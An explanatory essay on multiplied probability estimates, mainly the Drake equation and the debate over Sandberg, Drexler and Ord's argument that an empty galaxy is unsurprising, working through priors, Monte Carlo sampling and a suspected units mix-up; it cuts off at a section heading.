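# How the prior on one factor can decide a multiplied probability estimate

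## Multiplying uncertain factors

A chain estimate is a number or probability obtained by multiplying several factors. People use one when they cannot measure a quantity directly but can estimate its parts. For example, nobody has counted the civilizations in the Galaxy, but astronomers have a fair idea of how many stars form each year and how many of those stars have planets. There is also no data on how often AI systems disempower the species that built them, but people can argue about whether such systems will exist, whether they would seek power and whether anyone could stop them.

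The method's weakness is that at least one factor is usually close to unknown, but the estimator still has to enter something for it. Some estimators enter a single best value, while others enter a probability distribution. Two distributions that seem to assume equally little can lead to very different answers.

### The Drake equation

The best-known chain estimate is the Drake equation. The astronomer Frank Drake wrote it down in 1961 as the agenda for a small meeting in Green Bank, West Virginia, on whether it was worth listening for radio signals from other civilizations. It gives N, the expected number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy:

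$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

The meanings below follow the SETI Institute's *SETI 101*, an introduction to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

| Factor | Meaning | Can it exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | suitable stars that form in the Galaxy per year | yes |
| $f_p$ | fraction of those stars with planets | no |
| $n_e$ | planets per system with an environment suitable for life | yes |
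| $f_l$ | fraction of those planets on which life arises | no |
| $f_i$ | fraction of planets with life on which intelligence emerges | no |
| $f_c$ | fraction of civilizations that produce detectable signals | no |
| $L$ | average number of years for which they produce them | yes |

Drake compared the calculation to estimating a university's enrolment by multiplying the number of freshmen who arrive each year by the number of years each stays. The first six factors give the number of new detectable civilizations per year, and $L$ is the average number of years a civilization remains detectable. The scientists at Green Bank guessed that the first six factors multiplied to about one a year. If $L$ is 10,000 years, $N$ is then 10,000, the figure Drake favoured. Other estimates of $N$ run from 1 to several million. Because $N$ is an expected number, it can be a fraction, and a value far below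 1 means that a galaxy like ours would usually contain no detectable civilizations.

In 1961 only the rate of star formation was known even roughly. *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026) gives a current value of about two solar masses of new stars a year. Since 1995 the discovery of thousands of planets around other stars has established $f_p$ and, less firmly, $n_e$. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, count only three of the seven factors as observable and note that the formula can therefore yield almost any number. Nadia Drake (2021), in *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*, reports that her father thought the answer could be no better than the least-known factor, which he took to be $L$. Much of the later dispute is about whether $L$ is the least-known factor.

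### A takeover estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses a chain of six steps to estimate the probability of a takeover, meaning the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI systems. The first step is that it is feasible to build capable, goal-directed AI systems, and the last is that humanity's disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. He gives a probability for each step, assuming that all the earlier steps have come true.

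Multiplying the overall probabilities of two events gives the chance of both only if the events are independent. Under the general multiplication rule, the chance of A and B together is the chance of A times the chance of B *given A*. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3, rain would cancel a match with probability 0.8, and nothing else could cancel it. The chance of rain and a cancelled match is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is also the overall chance of cancellation. Multiplying the chance of rain by that overall chance would give 0.072, which is too low by a factor of more than three (own calculation).

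The shortcut works only if the events are independent, meaning that one occurring doesn't change the probability of the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, for a chain of the same kind, that this assumption is unnecessary if the steps are properly conditional. Most of the Drake factors are also conditional. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) treats them as conditional probabilities, each depending at least on the factor before it. For example, $f_i$ is a fraction of the planets that already have life, not of all planets.

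### Point estimates, priors and sampling

A point estimate is a single best value for a factor, with no range around it. Drake's 10,000 is a product of point estimates. The alternative is to give each uncertain factor a prior, a probability distribution representing what someone thinks about the factor before using the evidence at issue. The prior on a poorly known factor can span many orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. For example, the range from 0.001 to 1 spans three.

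When the answer is a distribution, one has to choose which feature of it to report. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the value with half the probability on either side. The two are equal in a symmetrical distribution, but they can be very far apart in an estimate made by multiplying uncertain factors, because a few enormous values raise the mean without moving the median. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a distribution for N with a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32.

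Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, a blog post about that paper, gives a good simplified example of the problem. God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails. The mean number of civilizations is five billion, which makes an empty sky seem mysterious, even though it had a 50% chance of happening. To judge whether the sky is empty, the useful quantity is the threshold probability, which is the chance that the unknown lies below (or above) a stated value.

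Exact formulas for the product of several distributions quickly get unwieldy, so most people use Monte Carlo sampling instead. A computer draws a random value for each factor from that factor's prior, multiplies the values, stores the product and repeats. One round with three factors might produce 0.4, 0.02 and 0.009, which multiply to 0.000072. After many rounds, the stored products approximate the distribution of the estimate. Their average approximates its mean, the middle product approximates its median, and the share of products below a given limit approximates the threshold probability for that limit.

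Spahn and Teufl ran 100,000 such rounds for their model of contact between civilizations. With that many rounds, the typical chance error in a share is below 0.2 percentage points (own calculation). More rounds would reduce this error further but would not correct for poor priors.

A program that draws each factor separately also treats the factors as independent, which means that learning the true value of one would not change the distribution for another. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Their means are 0.5, and if they are independent, the mean of the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If instead they always take the same value because they share a cause, the product is 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, and its mean is 0.41 (own calculation). A chain can therefore get every conditional step right and still give a wrong estimate because the estimator's errors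 about the steps are correlated. Sandberg and colleagues treat the Drake factors as uncorrelated in their main calculation.

### Three priors

A uniform prior between 0 and 1 gives equal weight to intervals of equal width, so the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 gets as much as the one from 0.8 to 0.9. This puts 90% of the weight above 0.1, which more or less rules out a very small value, even though the prior looks neutral.

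A log-uniform prior gives equal weight to every power of ten between two stated limits. The range from 0.001 to 0.01 gets as much as the range from 0.1 to 1, although it is a hundred times narrower. The limits have to be stated, and the lower one has to be above zero, because there are infinitely many powers of ten on the way down. Between limits a and b the probability density at x is 1/(x ln(b/a)), where ln is the natural logarithm. To get the mean, one multiplies the density by x and integrates. The x cancels, which leaves a constant over an interval of length b − a:

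$$\text{mean} = \frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)}$$

The median is the square root of ab, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

A log-normal prior is a bell curve over the logarithm of the quantity. About two thirds of its weight lies within one standard deviation of the median, where the standard deviation is measured in orders of magnitude. Its tails extend indefinitely in both directions.

The width of a log-normal needs a unit, which is easy to overlook. For the rate of abiogenesis (the origin of life from non-living matter), Sandberg and colleagues use a log-normal with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, repeated the sampling and list that prior only as a log-normal with the numbers 1 and 50. They found a 48% chance that N is below 1, against 52% in the original, and a 26% chance that humanity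 is alone in the observable universe, against 38%. If the 50 is in natural-log units, the standard deviation is only about 22 orders of magnitude. This narrower prior gives results very close to both of the lower figures (own calculation), so a mismatch of units probably explains the whole difference.

Suppose someone knows only that a factor lies between 0.001 and 1. The table compares the three priors. The log-normal prior has 99.7% of its weight within those limits. All values are our own calculations.

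| Prior | Mean | Median | Chance of being below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 1% |
| Log-uniform | 0.145 | 0.032 | 33% |
| Log-normal (standard deviation half an order of magnitude) | 0.061 | 0.032 | 16% |

A log-uniform prior from 0.001 to 1 has a mean of 0.999/ln(1000), or about 0.145. The chance of a value below 0.01 is one in three, because those values cover one of the range's three powers of ten. Under a uniform prior on the same range, that chance is 0.009/0.999, or about 0.9%.

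Changing the prior from uniform to log-uniform thus divides the mean by about 3.5 and multiplies the chance of a value below 0.01 by about 37, even though both priors are consistent with the one thing known about the factor. Practitioners use both shapes. Spahn and Teufl, for example, use log-uniform priors for durations, such as 10 to 10,000 years for a civilization's detectable stage, and uniform priors between 0 and 1 for the chances of extinction. They admit that the ranges are arbitrary.

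### Why one small factor is enough

No factor in a product of probabilities can exceed 1. If one factor is a millionth, the product is at most a millionth, even if all the others are 1. A factor close to 1 leaves the product of the others almost unchanged, so it cannot offset a very small one. This is why the weight a prior places near zero matters much more than the weight it places near 1.

In the Drake equation, large values of $R_*$ and $L$ can offset a small factor, but only up to a limit. In the priors that Baak and Snoek tabulate from the 2018 paper, $R_*$ goes up to 100 stars a year, $L$ goes up to ten billion years, and no other factor exceeds 1. The product of all the factors except $f_l$ is therefore at most $10^{12}$. If life arises on fewer than one suitable planet in a trillion, N is below 1 whatever the other factors are (own calculation).

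A factor's width matters as well as its ceiling. When factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add, and each variance grows with the square of the factor's width, so the widest factor contributes disproportionately. Among the six factors in that table other than $f_l$, $L$ spans eight orders of magnitude, $f_i$ spans three, and the rest span at most two. $L$ therefore supplies 77% of the variance in the logarithm of their product (own calculation). Frank Drake was right about the least-known factor if $f_l$ is left out, but $f_l$ cannot be ignored when the prior on the rate of abiogenesis is 50 orders of magnitude wide.

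Chains about AI need not be as lopsided as Drake's. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches, the chance of success and the damage, using distributions fitted to estimates from human experts and from language models playing experts. No single factor dominated the increase in risk that they attributed to AI. Their human experts also disagreed far more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1 but can still be extremely close to zero. This evidence comes from one field and a small panel.

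How much the choice of prior matters depends on the question the product is meant to answer. Suppose the other factors of a chain multiply to 0.2, and the last one is the factor from the table. The mean of the product is 0.10 under the uniform prior and 0.029 under the log-uniform prior. If the lower limit of the log-uniform prior drops from a thousandth to a trillionth, the mean falls only to about 0.007. Over the same three priors, the chance that the product lies below 0.002 rises from 1% to 33% to 83% (own calculation). The overall probability gets smaller each time but might still justify the same precautions. If "negligible" means below 0.002, however, the answer to whether the product is negligible changes from "almost certainly not" under the uniform prior to "probably" under the wider log-uniform prior.

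## The case that an empty galaxy should not surprise us

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the size and age of the Galaxy, which seem to make other civilizations likely, and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked colleagues over lunch where everybody was. The usual solutions add a mechanism, such as civilizations hiding, losing interest in travel, or destroying themselves before they spread.

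Sandberg and colleagues argue that the conflict comes from treating poorly known factors as if someone had measured them, and that it disappears once each factor gets a range wide enough to reflect our uncertainty about it. They say that someone who considered current knowledge before looking at the sky should have given a substantial probability to finding it empty, though they don't claim that we are alone.

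### Nine factors between 0 and 0.2

They begin with a toy model. Nine independent factors multiply to give the probability that a civilization arises at a given star, and each has a uniform prior from 0 to 0.2. The obvious point estimate for each factor is 0.1, the middle of its range, which makes the chance per star one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars then has 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is

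$$(1-10^{-9})^{10^{11}} \approx e^{-100} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44}$$

Anyone who believed that number would have to treat an empty galaxy as a serious anomaly. When Sandberg and colleagues instead draw each of the nine factors from its prior, the galaxy is empty in 21% of the draws.

The mean is still 100, but the draws account for errors that affect every star at once. If one of the nine factors is really 0.0001, it is 0.0001 everywhere, and adding more stars does not average the error away. The point-estimate calculation instead treats the galaxy as 100 billion separate chances, which makes at least one success nearly certain. Across the draws, the median is only about 9 expected civilizations per galaxy, and about a quarter of the draws give less than one (own calculation).

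The priors in this example are uniform, so each factor has only a 5% chance of being below 0.01. The 21% therefore comes from multiplying many moderately uncertain factors, without any prior that favours small numbers.

The coin flip example from Slate Star Codex is the same argument with a single factor. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, credits the idea to a reader's comment. He thinks people could debate the exact parameter values forever, but he finds it hard to argue with replacing point estimates with distributions. He is right to separate the two issues, because the toy model shows that point estimates can create an apparent paradox where none exists, but whether they did so in the real case depends on the real factors.

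### Resampling the published estimates

The least controversial way to get ranges for the real factors is to use estimates that other people have published. Sandberg and colleagues collected these for each Drake factor. In each round of their simulation, they drew one published value per factor at random and multiplied them. N was below 1 in 30% of the draws and below $10^{-10}$ in 10%. The nearest civilization was less than a kiloparsec (about 3,300 light years) away half the time, but there was a real chance that it lay far beyond the observable universe.

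Published guesses are evidence about what researchers believe, not about the Galaxy. The three authors think that these guesses lean towards optimism, because sceptics about alien life seldom publish numbers, and that their ranges are too narrow. They argue only that if even these guesses leave a 30% chance of an empty galaxy, a range corrected for both problems should leave a larger one. The 10% figure is less certain than the 30%, since its confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 20%.

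Drawing each factor separately also breaks up the combinations of values that individual authors chose, including any they may have adjusted to bring N close to 1 or to the value of L.

### Priors from current knowledge

In their second method, Sandberg and colleagues set the ranges themselves.

| Factor | Prior | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | log-uniform, 1 to 100 per year | astronomical data allow 2 to 16 solar masses a year |
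| $f_p$ | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | different methods are converging on about 1 |
| $n_e$ | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | counts little more than rocky planets in a habitable zone |
| $f_l$ | calculated from a log-normal rate with median 1 and standard deviation 50 orders of magnitude | models of the chemistry of abiogenesis |
| $f_i$ | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | published estimates |
| $f_c$ | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | published estimates |
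| $L$ | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion years | plausible lifetimes, up to roughly the age of the Galaxy |

Some of these ranges depend on where one draws the line between factors. Estimates of $n_e$ run from below $10^{-12}$, in arguments that Earth is a rare kind of planet, to above 1 if icy moons count. Much of that disagreement is about which requirements belong to the planet and which to the origin of life. The paper sets few requirements for a planet, which keeps the range for $n_e$ narrow, and counts the remaining difficulties under $f_l$.

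$L$ has a ceiling because the Drake equation assumes a steady state, in which old civilizations disappear as fast as new ones arise. A civilization that could last 100 billion years has not had time to do so, and a longer lifetime would not put more civilizations in the Galaxy today.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" treats $f_i$ as just as uncertain as $f_l$ in principle. All life on Earth today stores its genes in DNA and translates them into proteins, but earlier life probably used RNA for both jobs. Life on another planet might get stuck at that stage, or acquire a genetic system that evolves too slowly to produce anything complex before the planet's star dies. To keep the model simple, the paper counts only life capable of evolving further in $f_l$ and gives $f_i$ the modest range found in the literature, which leaves nearly all the deep uncertainty in $f_l$.

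### Fifty orders of magnitude

They treat abiogenesis as a chemical event that happens at random in suitable material. Let $\lambda$ be the rate per unit of volume and time, $V$ the volume of material on a planet, and $t$ the time available. The expected number of events on the planet is $\lambda V t$. For random, independent events with an expected number $m$, the chance of none at all is $e^{-m}$, so the chance of at least one is

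$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

When $\lambda V t$ is tiny, $f_l$ nearly equals it. When $\lambda V t$ is 5, $f_l$ is 0.993, and raising the rate further makes almost no difference.

Each of the three quantities adds to the width. The time available might be ten million years, if life can start only during a rare geological episode, or ten billion, if it can start whenever a planet is habitable, a range of three orders of magnitude. The volume might be an ocean or a thin film on warm rock where the right molecules are concentrated. Sandberg and colleagues allow at least 20 orders of magnitude for the volume.

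Most of the width comes from the rate $\lambda$. Its extreme upper limit is the rate at which bacteria divide, since no spontaneous process is likely to assemble a living thing faster than living things copy themselves. The lower end comes from an analogy with protein folding. A protein is a chain of small units, called residues, that works only when folded into a particular shape. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, give the numbers for a chain of 300 residues. Each link between residues has two angles, and each angle has three likely positions, so there are nine combinations per link and more than $10^{285}$ shapes for the whole chain. If concentrated protein filled a volume the size of Earth's oceans and each molecule tried a trillion shapes a second, finding one particular shape by chance would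 still take far more than $10^{200}$ times the present age of the universe.

Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences whose physics guides them to the right shape. There was no evolution before life, so if the first self-copying system needed a specific arrangement of many parts, blind search may have been the only way to find it.

The range is so wide because the number of parts appears in the exponent. Each extra link divides the chance of success by nine, almost an order of magnitude. If two chemists have an ordinary disagreement about whether the necessary arrangement has 50 links or 150, their estimates of the rate differ by 95 orders of magnitude (own calculation).

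The analogy supports the claim that nobody can currently exclude an extremely low rate of life starting. It does not establish that life is rare, because some unknown chemistry could have provided a shortcut, in which case life might start almost anywhere. Sandberg and colleagues settle on a range of 200 orders of magnitude for the product $\lambda V t$ and regard this as conservative. A log-normal prior with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude has about 95% of its weight inside a range of that width (own calculation).

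They also had to choose where to centre the distribution, which they say is highly unclear. They put the median at one abiogenesis event per habitable planet, a high value that makes their conclusion harder to reach. The resulting prior on $f_l$ is very nearly Alexander's coin. Although its mean is 0.5 and its median is 0.63, it puts a probability of about 48% on values below 0.01, about 49% on values above 0.99, and only 2% on values in between (own calculation).

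### The results and how robust they are

These priors produce the mean of 27 million and the median of 0.32 mentioned earlier. Sandberg and colleagues find a 52% chance that N is below 1, which would leave us alone in the Galaxy, and a nearly 38% chance that N is below $10^{-10}$, which would leave us alone in the observable universe.

Readers can check the mean by multiplying the means of the seven factors. In the order of the table, this gives 21.5 × 0.39 × 0.39 × 0.5 × 0.145 × 0.215 × 543 million, or about 28 million (own calculation).

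A rough check shows that the 38% comes from the wide prior on the rate of abiogenesis. The medians of the six factors other than $f_l$ multiply to about 3,000, so for N to fall below $10^{-10}$, that rate has to be below about $10^{-13.5}$ per planet. The prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so even a rate this tiny is only 0.27 standard deviations below the median. A normal table gives a 39% chance of a value that low (own calculation).

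The other factors contribute little to the chance that we are alone. Only about 5 of the 52 percentage points come from draws in which abiogenesis happens more than once per habitable planet on average (own calculation). Sandberg and colleagues confirmed this by fixing every factor except $f_l$ at the most optimistic point estimate in the literature. They still found a 41% chance that N is below 1 and a 32% chance that it is below $10^{-10}$.

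They also tried raising the median rate of abiogenesis by ten orders of magnitude, so that life would typically start about once a year on a habitable planet, and reported that the effect was minor. The effect is small because ten orders of magnitude is only a fifth of the prior's standard deviation. The chance that we are alone drops to about 45% for the Galaxy and about 32% for the observable universe (own calculation). Someone who wants to restore the paradox therefore has to argue that the prior is too wide, since raising the best guess for how easily life starts changes little.

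### What the empty sky adds

All these figures describe expectations before anyone looks. Sandberg and colleagues use Bayes' rule to account for the fact that nobody has found aliens. For each possible N, they multiply its prior weight by the chance of seeing nothing if that N were true, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. The result depends on what counts as the observation, and they try four versions.

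| Observation | N below 1 | N below $10^{-10}$ | Median $f_l$ | Median $L$ (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilization among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilization within 18 parsecs (59 light years) | 57% | 42% | 0.000003 | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | $4 \times 10^{-19}$ | 900,000 |
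| No interstellar settlers have reached us | 99.6% | 85% | $3 \times 10^{-38}$ | 1,000,000 |

Radio searches change the probabilities by only a few percentage points, because they have covered so little of the Galaxy that they rule out only a Galaxy crowded with civilizations. The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole Galaxy are around ten million years, a tiny fraction of its age, so even one expanding civilization should have reached us long ago.

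That inference holds only if some alien civilization would have expanded and we would have noticed. The authors allow for a systematic failure, such as aliens all being undetectable for the same reason, by mixing the updated distribution with the original one. If there is a 10% chance that we would have seen nothing however many settlers there were, the 99.6% falls to roughly 90% (own calculation), so we are still probably alone in the Galaxy.

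For the survey row, the authors also assumed a 50% probability that a civilization can capture most of its galaxy's starlight at all, and a 1% chance that any given civilization succeeds.

### Why the update says little about survival

Robin Hanson's "Great Filter" is the idea that at least one step between dead matter and a civilization that spreads through space must be very improbable. Humanity has already passed that step if it is the origin of life, but probably has a short future if it is the survival of a technological civilization. An empty sky can therefore seem like a bad sign for humanity's future.

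Sandberg and colleagues conclude that it is a very weak one. Seeing nothing lowers the estimate of the product, mostly by lowering the estimates of the factors with the broadest priors. Suppose one factor is log-uniform over the 100 orders of magnitude below 1, another is log-uniform over the four below 1, and we learn that their product is below $10^{-10}$. The geometric mean of the wide factor falls by a factor of about 10,000, while that of the narrow one falls by about 3% (own calculation). Most of the wide factor's prior weight was already on values low enough to explain the observation, so the narrow factor needs almost no revision.

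In the Drake equation, $f_l$ is the factor with the wide prior. Its median falls by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, while the median of $L$ falls by at most about half. The paper uses this difference to support a guess that the improbable step lies in our past.

Their figures for $f_l$ overstate the contrast somewhat. $f_l$ is almost equally likely to be near 0 or near 1, so its median falls on the boundary between the two clusters. Moving less than one percentage point of probability from the upper cluster to the lower one reduces the median from 0.64 to 0.09 (own calculation).

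The model's structure also partly explains why $L$ is unchanged in the settlement row. The paper's settlement formula uses N divided by $L$, the number of new civilizations per year, because settlers who arrived long ago would still be here whether or not their home world kept transmitting. Under any priors, then, we can't learn much about $L$ from whether we see settlers. We could learn about the chance that a young civilization survives long enough to expand, but the model has no separate factor for that.

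Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would fail if research narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if $f_c$, the fraction of civilizations that become detectable, turned out to be radically uncertain. In either case, the explanation for the empty galaxy would be more likely to lie in the future.

### Publication and later work

Oxford's research archive still lists the paper by Sandberg and colleagues as neither published nor peer reviewed. The university submitted it as a working paper to the United Kingdom's 2021 national research assessment.

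Two of the paper's printed formulas do not fit its reported results. The formula for the 18-parsec case gives the probability of at least one civilization nearby, but the calculation needs the probability of none. The settlement formula, as printed, makes our seeing no settlers at least two thirds as likely in a crowded galaxy as in an empty one. Evidence that weak could raise the probability of an empty galaxy from 52% to at most 62% (own calculation), but the reported figure is 99.6%. The supplement includes several alternative settlement models, and the 99.6% may come from one of them. The lower ends of the reported ranges, 53% and 39%, do not depend on that figure.

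The 2018 paper argued only that we should not be surprised if intelligent life is rare. Two of its three authors, Sandberg and Drexler, later made a stronger claim in a peer-reviewed journal with Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They modelled four transitions on the way to intelligent life: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They used log-uniform priors for how long each transition takes and updated on when each one happened on Earth. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's habitable lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, and that intelligent life is therefore exceptionally rare.

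Ord's later work complicates the reassuring part of the argument. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) model civilizations that expand between galaxies and prevent new ones from arising in the regions they fill. They adopt the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the rule that we should reason as if we were randomly drawn from all possible observers. It favours hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation, as members of a young civilization in an unoccupied region. The 2018 calculation does not include this weighting.

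Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which civilizations like ours appear, with a log-uniform prior over a very wide range, and let $q$ be the fraction of them that go on to expand. The prior density is proportional to $1/\gamma$. The number of observers like us is proportional to $\gamma$ times the share of space that is still empty, $e^{-k\gamma q}$, where $k$ depends on the speed of expansion and the history of the universe. The weight that SIA gives to a value of $q$, on top of its prior, is then

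$$\int \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\gamma\, e^{-k\gamma q}\, d\gamma \approx \frac{1}{kq}$$

Small values of $q$ become more probable under SIA because they let many young civilizations arise without filling the universe. If someone thought $q$ was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, SIA would make 0.1 five times as likely as 0.5, and the expected chance of reaching the expansion stage would drop from 30% to about 17% (own calculation). The wide prior on $\gamma$ does not prevent this drop. Olson and Ord find that SIA also raises the probability of every independent risk, including extinction, that all young civilizations face on the way to expansion.

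They acknowledge reasons to doubt SIA and propose a test. The same reasoning strongly favours a low maximum speed for intergalactic travel, since slow expansion also leaves more room for newcomers. Someone who began with even odds between a tenth and nine tenths of the speed of light should end up 99.9% confident in the slower figure. If engineers find that much faster craft are practical, that would discredit both the speed prediction and the pessimism about survival.

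## The case that the prior on the origin of life decides the answer

Critics of Sandberg and colleagues mostly accept that point estimates can create a false paradox, but they object to the numbers that replaced those estimates. The 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and the 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe both depend on a prior for abiogenesis with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The critics argue that other priors, at least as reasonable, would make an empty universe nearly impossible again.

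### A ceiling without a floor

Four of the seven Drake factors are fractions, which cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, and this makes the method lopsided. A new reason to be unsure about the rate of abiogenesis widens the prior in both directions, but only the added probability of very low rates changes the result much. Enough uncertainties could therefore seem to prove that we are alone.

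With the paper's median of one abiogenesis event per habitable planet, widening the prior raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe, but only up to a limit. The chance is 0.8% with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, 10% with 10 orders, 25% with 20, 39% with 50, and 47% with 200 (own calculation). It can't pass 50%, because half of the prior's weight always stays on rates that put life on most habitable planets.

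The objection is stronger when the new uncertainty is about how many ways life can begin. Suppose chemists find that a different set of molecules might also start life. This should make life seem more common, since a second route can only add to the first. An estimator who responds by extending the prior on $f_l$ to lower values makes life seem rarer instead.

The remedy is to multiply requirements but add alternatives. With two independent routes that each had the paper's prior, the observable universe would be empty only if both were extremely slow. The chance of that is about 0.39 × 0.39, or 15%. With five routes, it is about 1% (own calculation). Real routes are not independent, because they might all fail for the same reason. For example, every self-copying system might need a long and exact arrangement of parts.

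Sandberg and colleagues put their prior on the total rate at which life starts, so their formula allows for many routes. But the calculation has no separate term for these routes, and the argument for the prior's width is based on one scenario, a blind search for a specific arrangement.

Critics also want to count moons as possible homes for life, which could raise $n_e$ by a factor of 10 to 100. Under the paper's prior, multiplying $n_e$ by 100 only lowers the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 39% to 38% (own calculation).

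### A coin toss between life everywhere and life nowhere

To see why a hundredfold change matters so little, it helps to separate $f_l$ from the other six factors. Each of those has a log-uniform prior, so the average of its logarithm is the midpoint of its range. In the order $R_*$, $f_p$, $n_e$, $f_i$, $f_c$ and $L$, the midpoints are

$$1 - 0.5 - 0.5 - 1.5 - 1 + 6 = 3.5$$

The six factors therefore typically multiply to about $10^{3.5}$, or 3,000. The standard deviation of the logarithm of their product is about 2.6 (own calculation), which is small compared with 50.

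In half of the draws, the rate of abiogenesis is above one event per habitable planet. Then $f_l$ is between 0.63 and 1, and N is roughly the product of the other six factors. We are alone in the Galaxy in about 10% of these draws and never alone in the observable universe, because the six factors can't multiply to less than $10^{-5}$.

In the other half, the rate is below one, usually far below. Its median is about $10^{-34}$, which the other factors have no hope of offsetting. We are alone in the Galaxy in about 94% of these draws and alone in the observable universe in about 79%. The headline results are averages over the two halves (own calculation):

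$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.94 = 0.52$$

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.79 \approx 0.39$$

The median of the prior determines how much weight each half gets. Sandberg and colleagues tested a shift of only a fifth of a standard deviation. If the median were one standard deviation higher than the paper's, at $10^{50}$ events per planet, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would be 10%. If it were one standard deviation lower, at $10^{-50}$, the chance would be 77% (own calculation).

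Lumina, which makes the modelling program Analytica, describes how it rebuilt the 2018 model in *Where is everybody?* and makes the same criticism. It thinks the paper's prior amounts to saying that life starts on a habitable world either almost always or almost never.

They show this by imagining that a probe finds microbes on Titan, a moon of Saturn so cold that life there would have to use liquid methane instead of water. They weight each draw by its value of $f_l$, since a high $f_l$ makes such a find more likely, and triple $n_e$ to count moons. The chance that we are alone in the Galaxy drops from 48.5% to 6.6%. They get nearly the same figure, 6.5%, when they instead assume from the start that life arises on every habitable world, so one discovery is enough to eliminate the half of the prior in which life almost never arises.

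A reader of the article suggested that even if the rest of our galaxy is probably empty, the 2,000 galaxies of the Virgo supercluster almost certainly contain another civilization. Lumina reran the model with 2,000 times as many stars, and the chance that we are alone fell only from 48.5% to 38%. With $f_l$ fixed at 1, the same increase in stars lowered it from 10% to 0.05%. Adding galaxies, like adding stars in the toy model, can't average out an error that is the same everywhere.

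### Natural logarithms

Lumina's 48% for the Galaxy matches Baak and Snoek's figure. Their results are probably lower than the published ones because of a mismatch of units, though Baak and Snoek attribute the gap to a "remarkably flat" tail in the original distribution of N. Lumina searched the original Python code for an explanation and found none.

Lumina's own formula supports the explanation from units. Its version of the factor is

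$$f_l = 1 - e^{-e^m}, \qquad m \sim \text{Normal}(0, 50)$$

Here $m$ is the natural logarithm of the rate, so the rate is $e^m$. A standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude would require the rate to be $10^m$. The table compares both readings with the reported results.

| Source | N below 1 | N below $10^{-10}$ | Median N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues | 52% | 38% | 0.32 |
| 50 orders of magnitude (own calculation) | 52% | 39% | 0.32 |
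| Lumina | 48% | not given | 1.8 |
| Baak and Snoek | 48% | 26% | not given |
| 50 natural-log units (own calculation) | 48% | 27% | 1.8 |

The remaining percentage point between 27% and 26% probably comes from the centre of the distribution. Baak and Snoek's prior has two numbers, 1 and 50. Software usually treats the first as the mean of the natural logarithm, which puts the median at $e$, or 2.7 events per planet, instead of 1. With that median, the results are 48% and 26% (own calculation).

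The mix-up of units remains an inference from the results, but it also fits the remark about the flat tail. Twenty orders of magnitude below the median, the wider bell curve is 8% below its peak and the narrower one is 35% below (own calculation).

The units also matter for Lumina's main complaint. Lumina calls the prior implausibly wide because the middle half of its weight runs from $2 \times 10^{-15}$ to $4 \times 10^{14}$ events per planet, a range of 29 orders of magnitude. Under the prior that Sandberg and colleagues describe, the middle half covers 67 orders of magnitude (own calculation).

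Lumina also points out that Sandberg and colleagues present two ways of calculating $f_l$. The second, which has no log-normal, multiplies a time, a volume and a rate per unit of time and volume, each with a log-uniform prior. The rate runs from $10^{-188}$ to $10^{15}$ per cubic metre per year. In this version, the chance that life is nearly universal is only 16%, and the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy rises to 84%. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe is about 78%, twice the published figure (own calculation).

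Replacing every prior with its median gives 2,000 civilizations in the Galaxy for the first version and $10^{-66}$ for the second. Lumina suspects that the paper's graph of N comes from the second version and its quoted numbers from the first. If so, that would also help explain the flat tail, since a log-uniform prior is flat on a logarithmic scale.

Lumina's article also illustrates what a coin-toss prior does. The second version has a mean $f_l$ of about 0.16. If $f_l$ is instead fixed at 0.16, so that life arises on about one habitable planet in six, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy falls from 84% to 17%. The mean is the same in both cases, but only the second version allows for a galaxy in which life almost never starts.

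### Treating $f_l$ like the other factors

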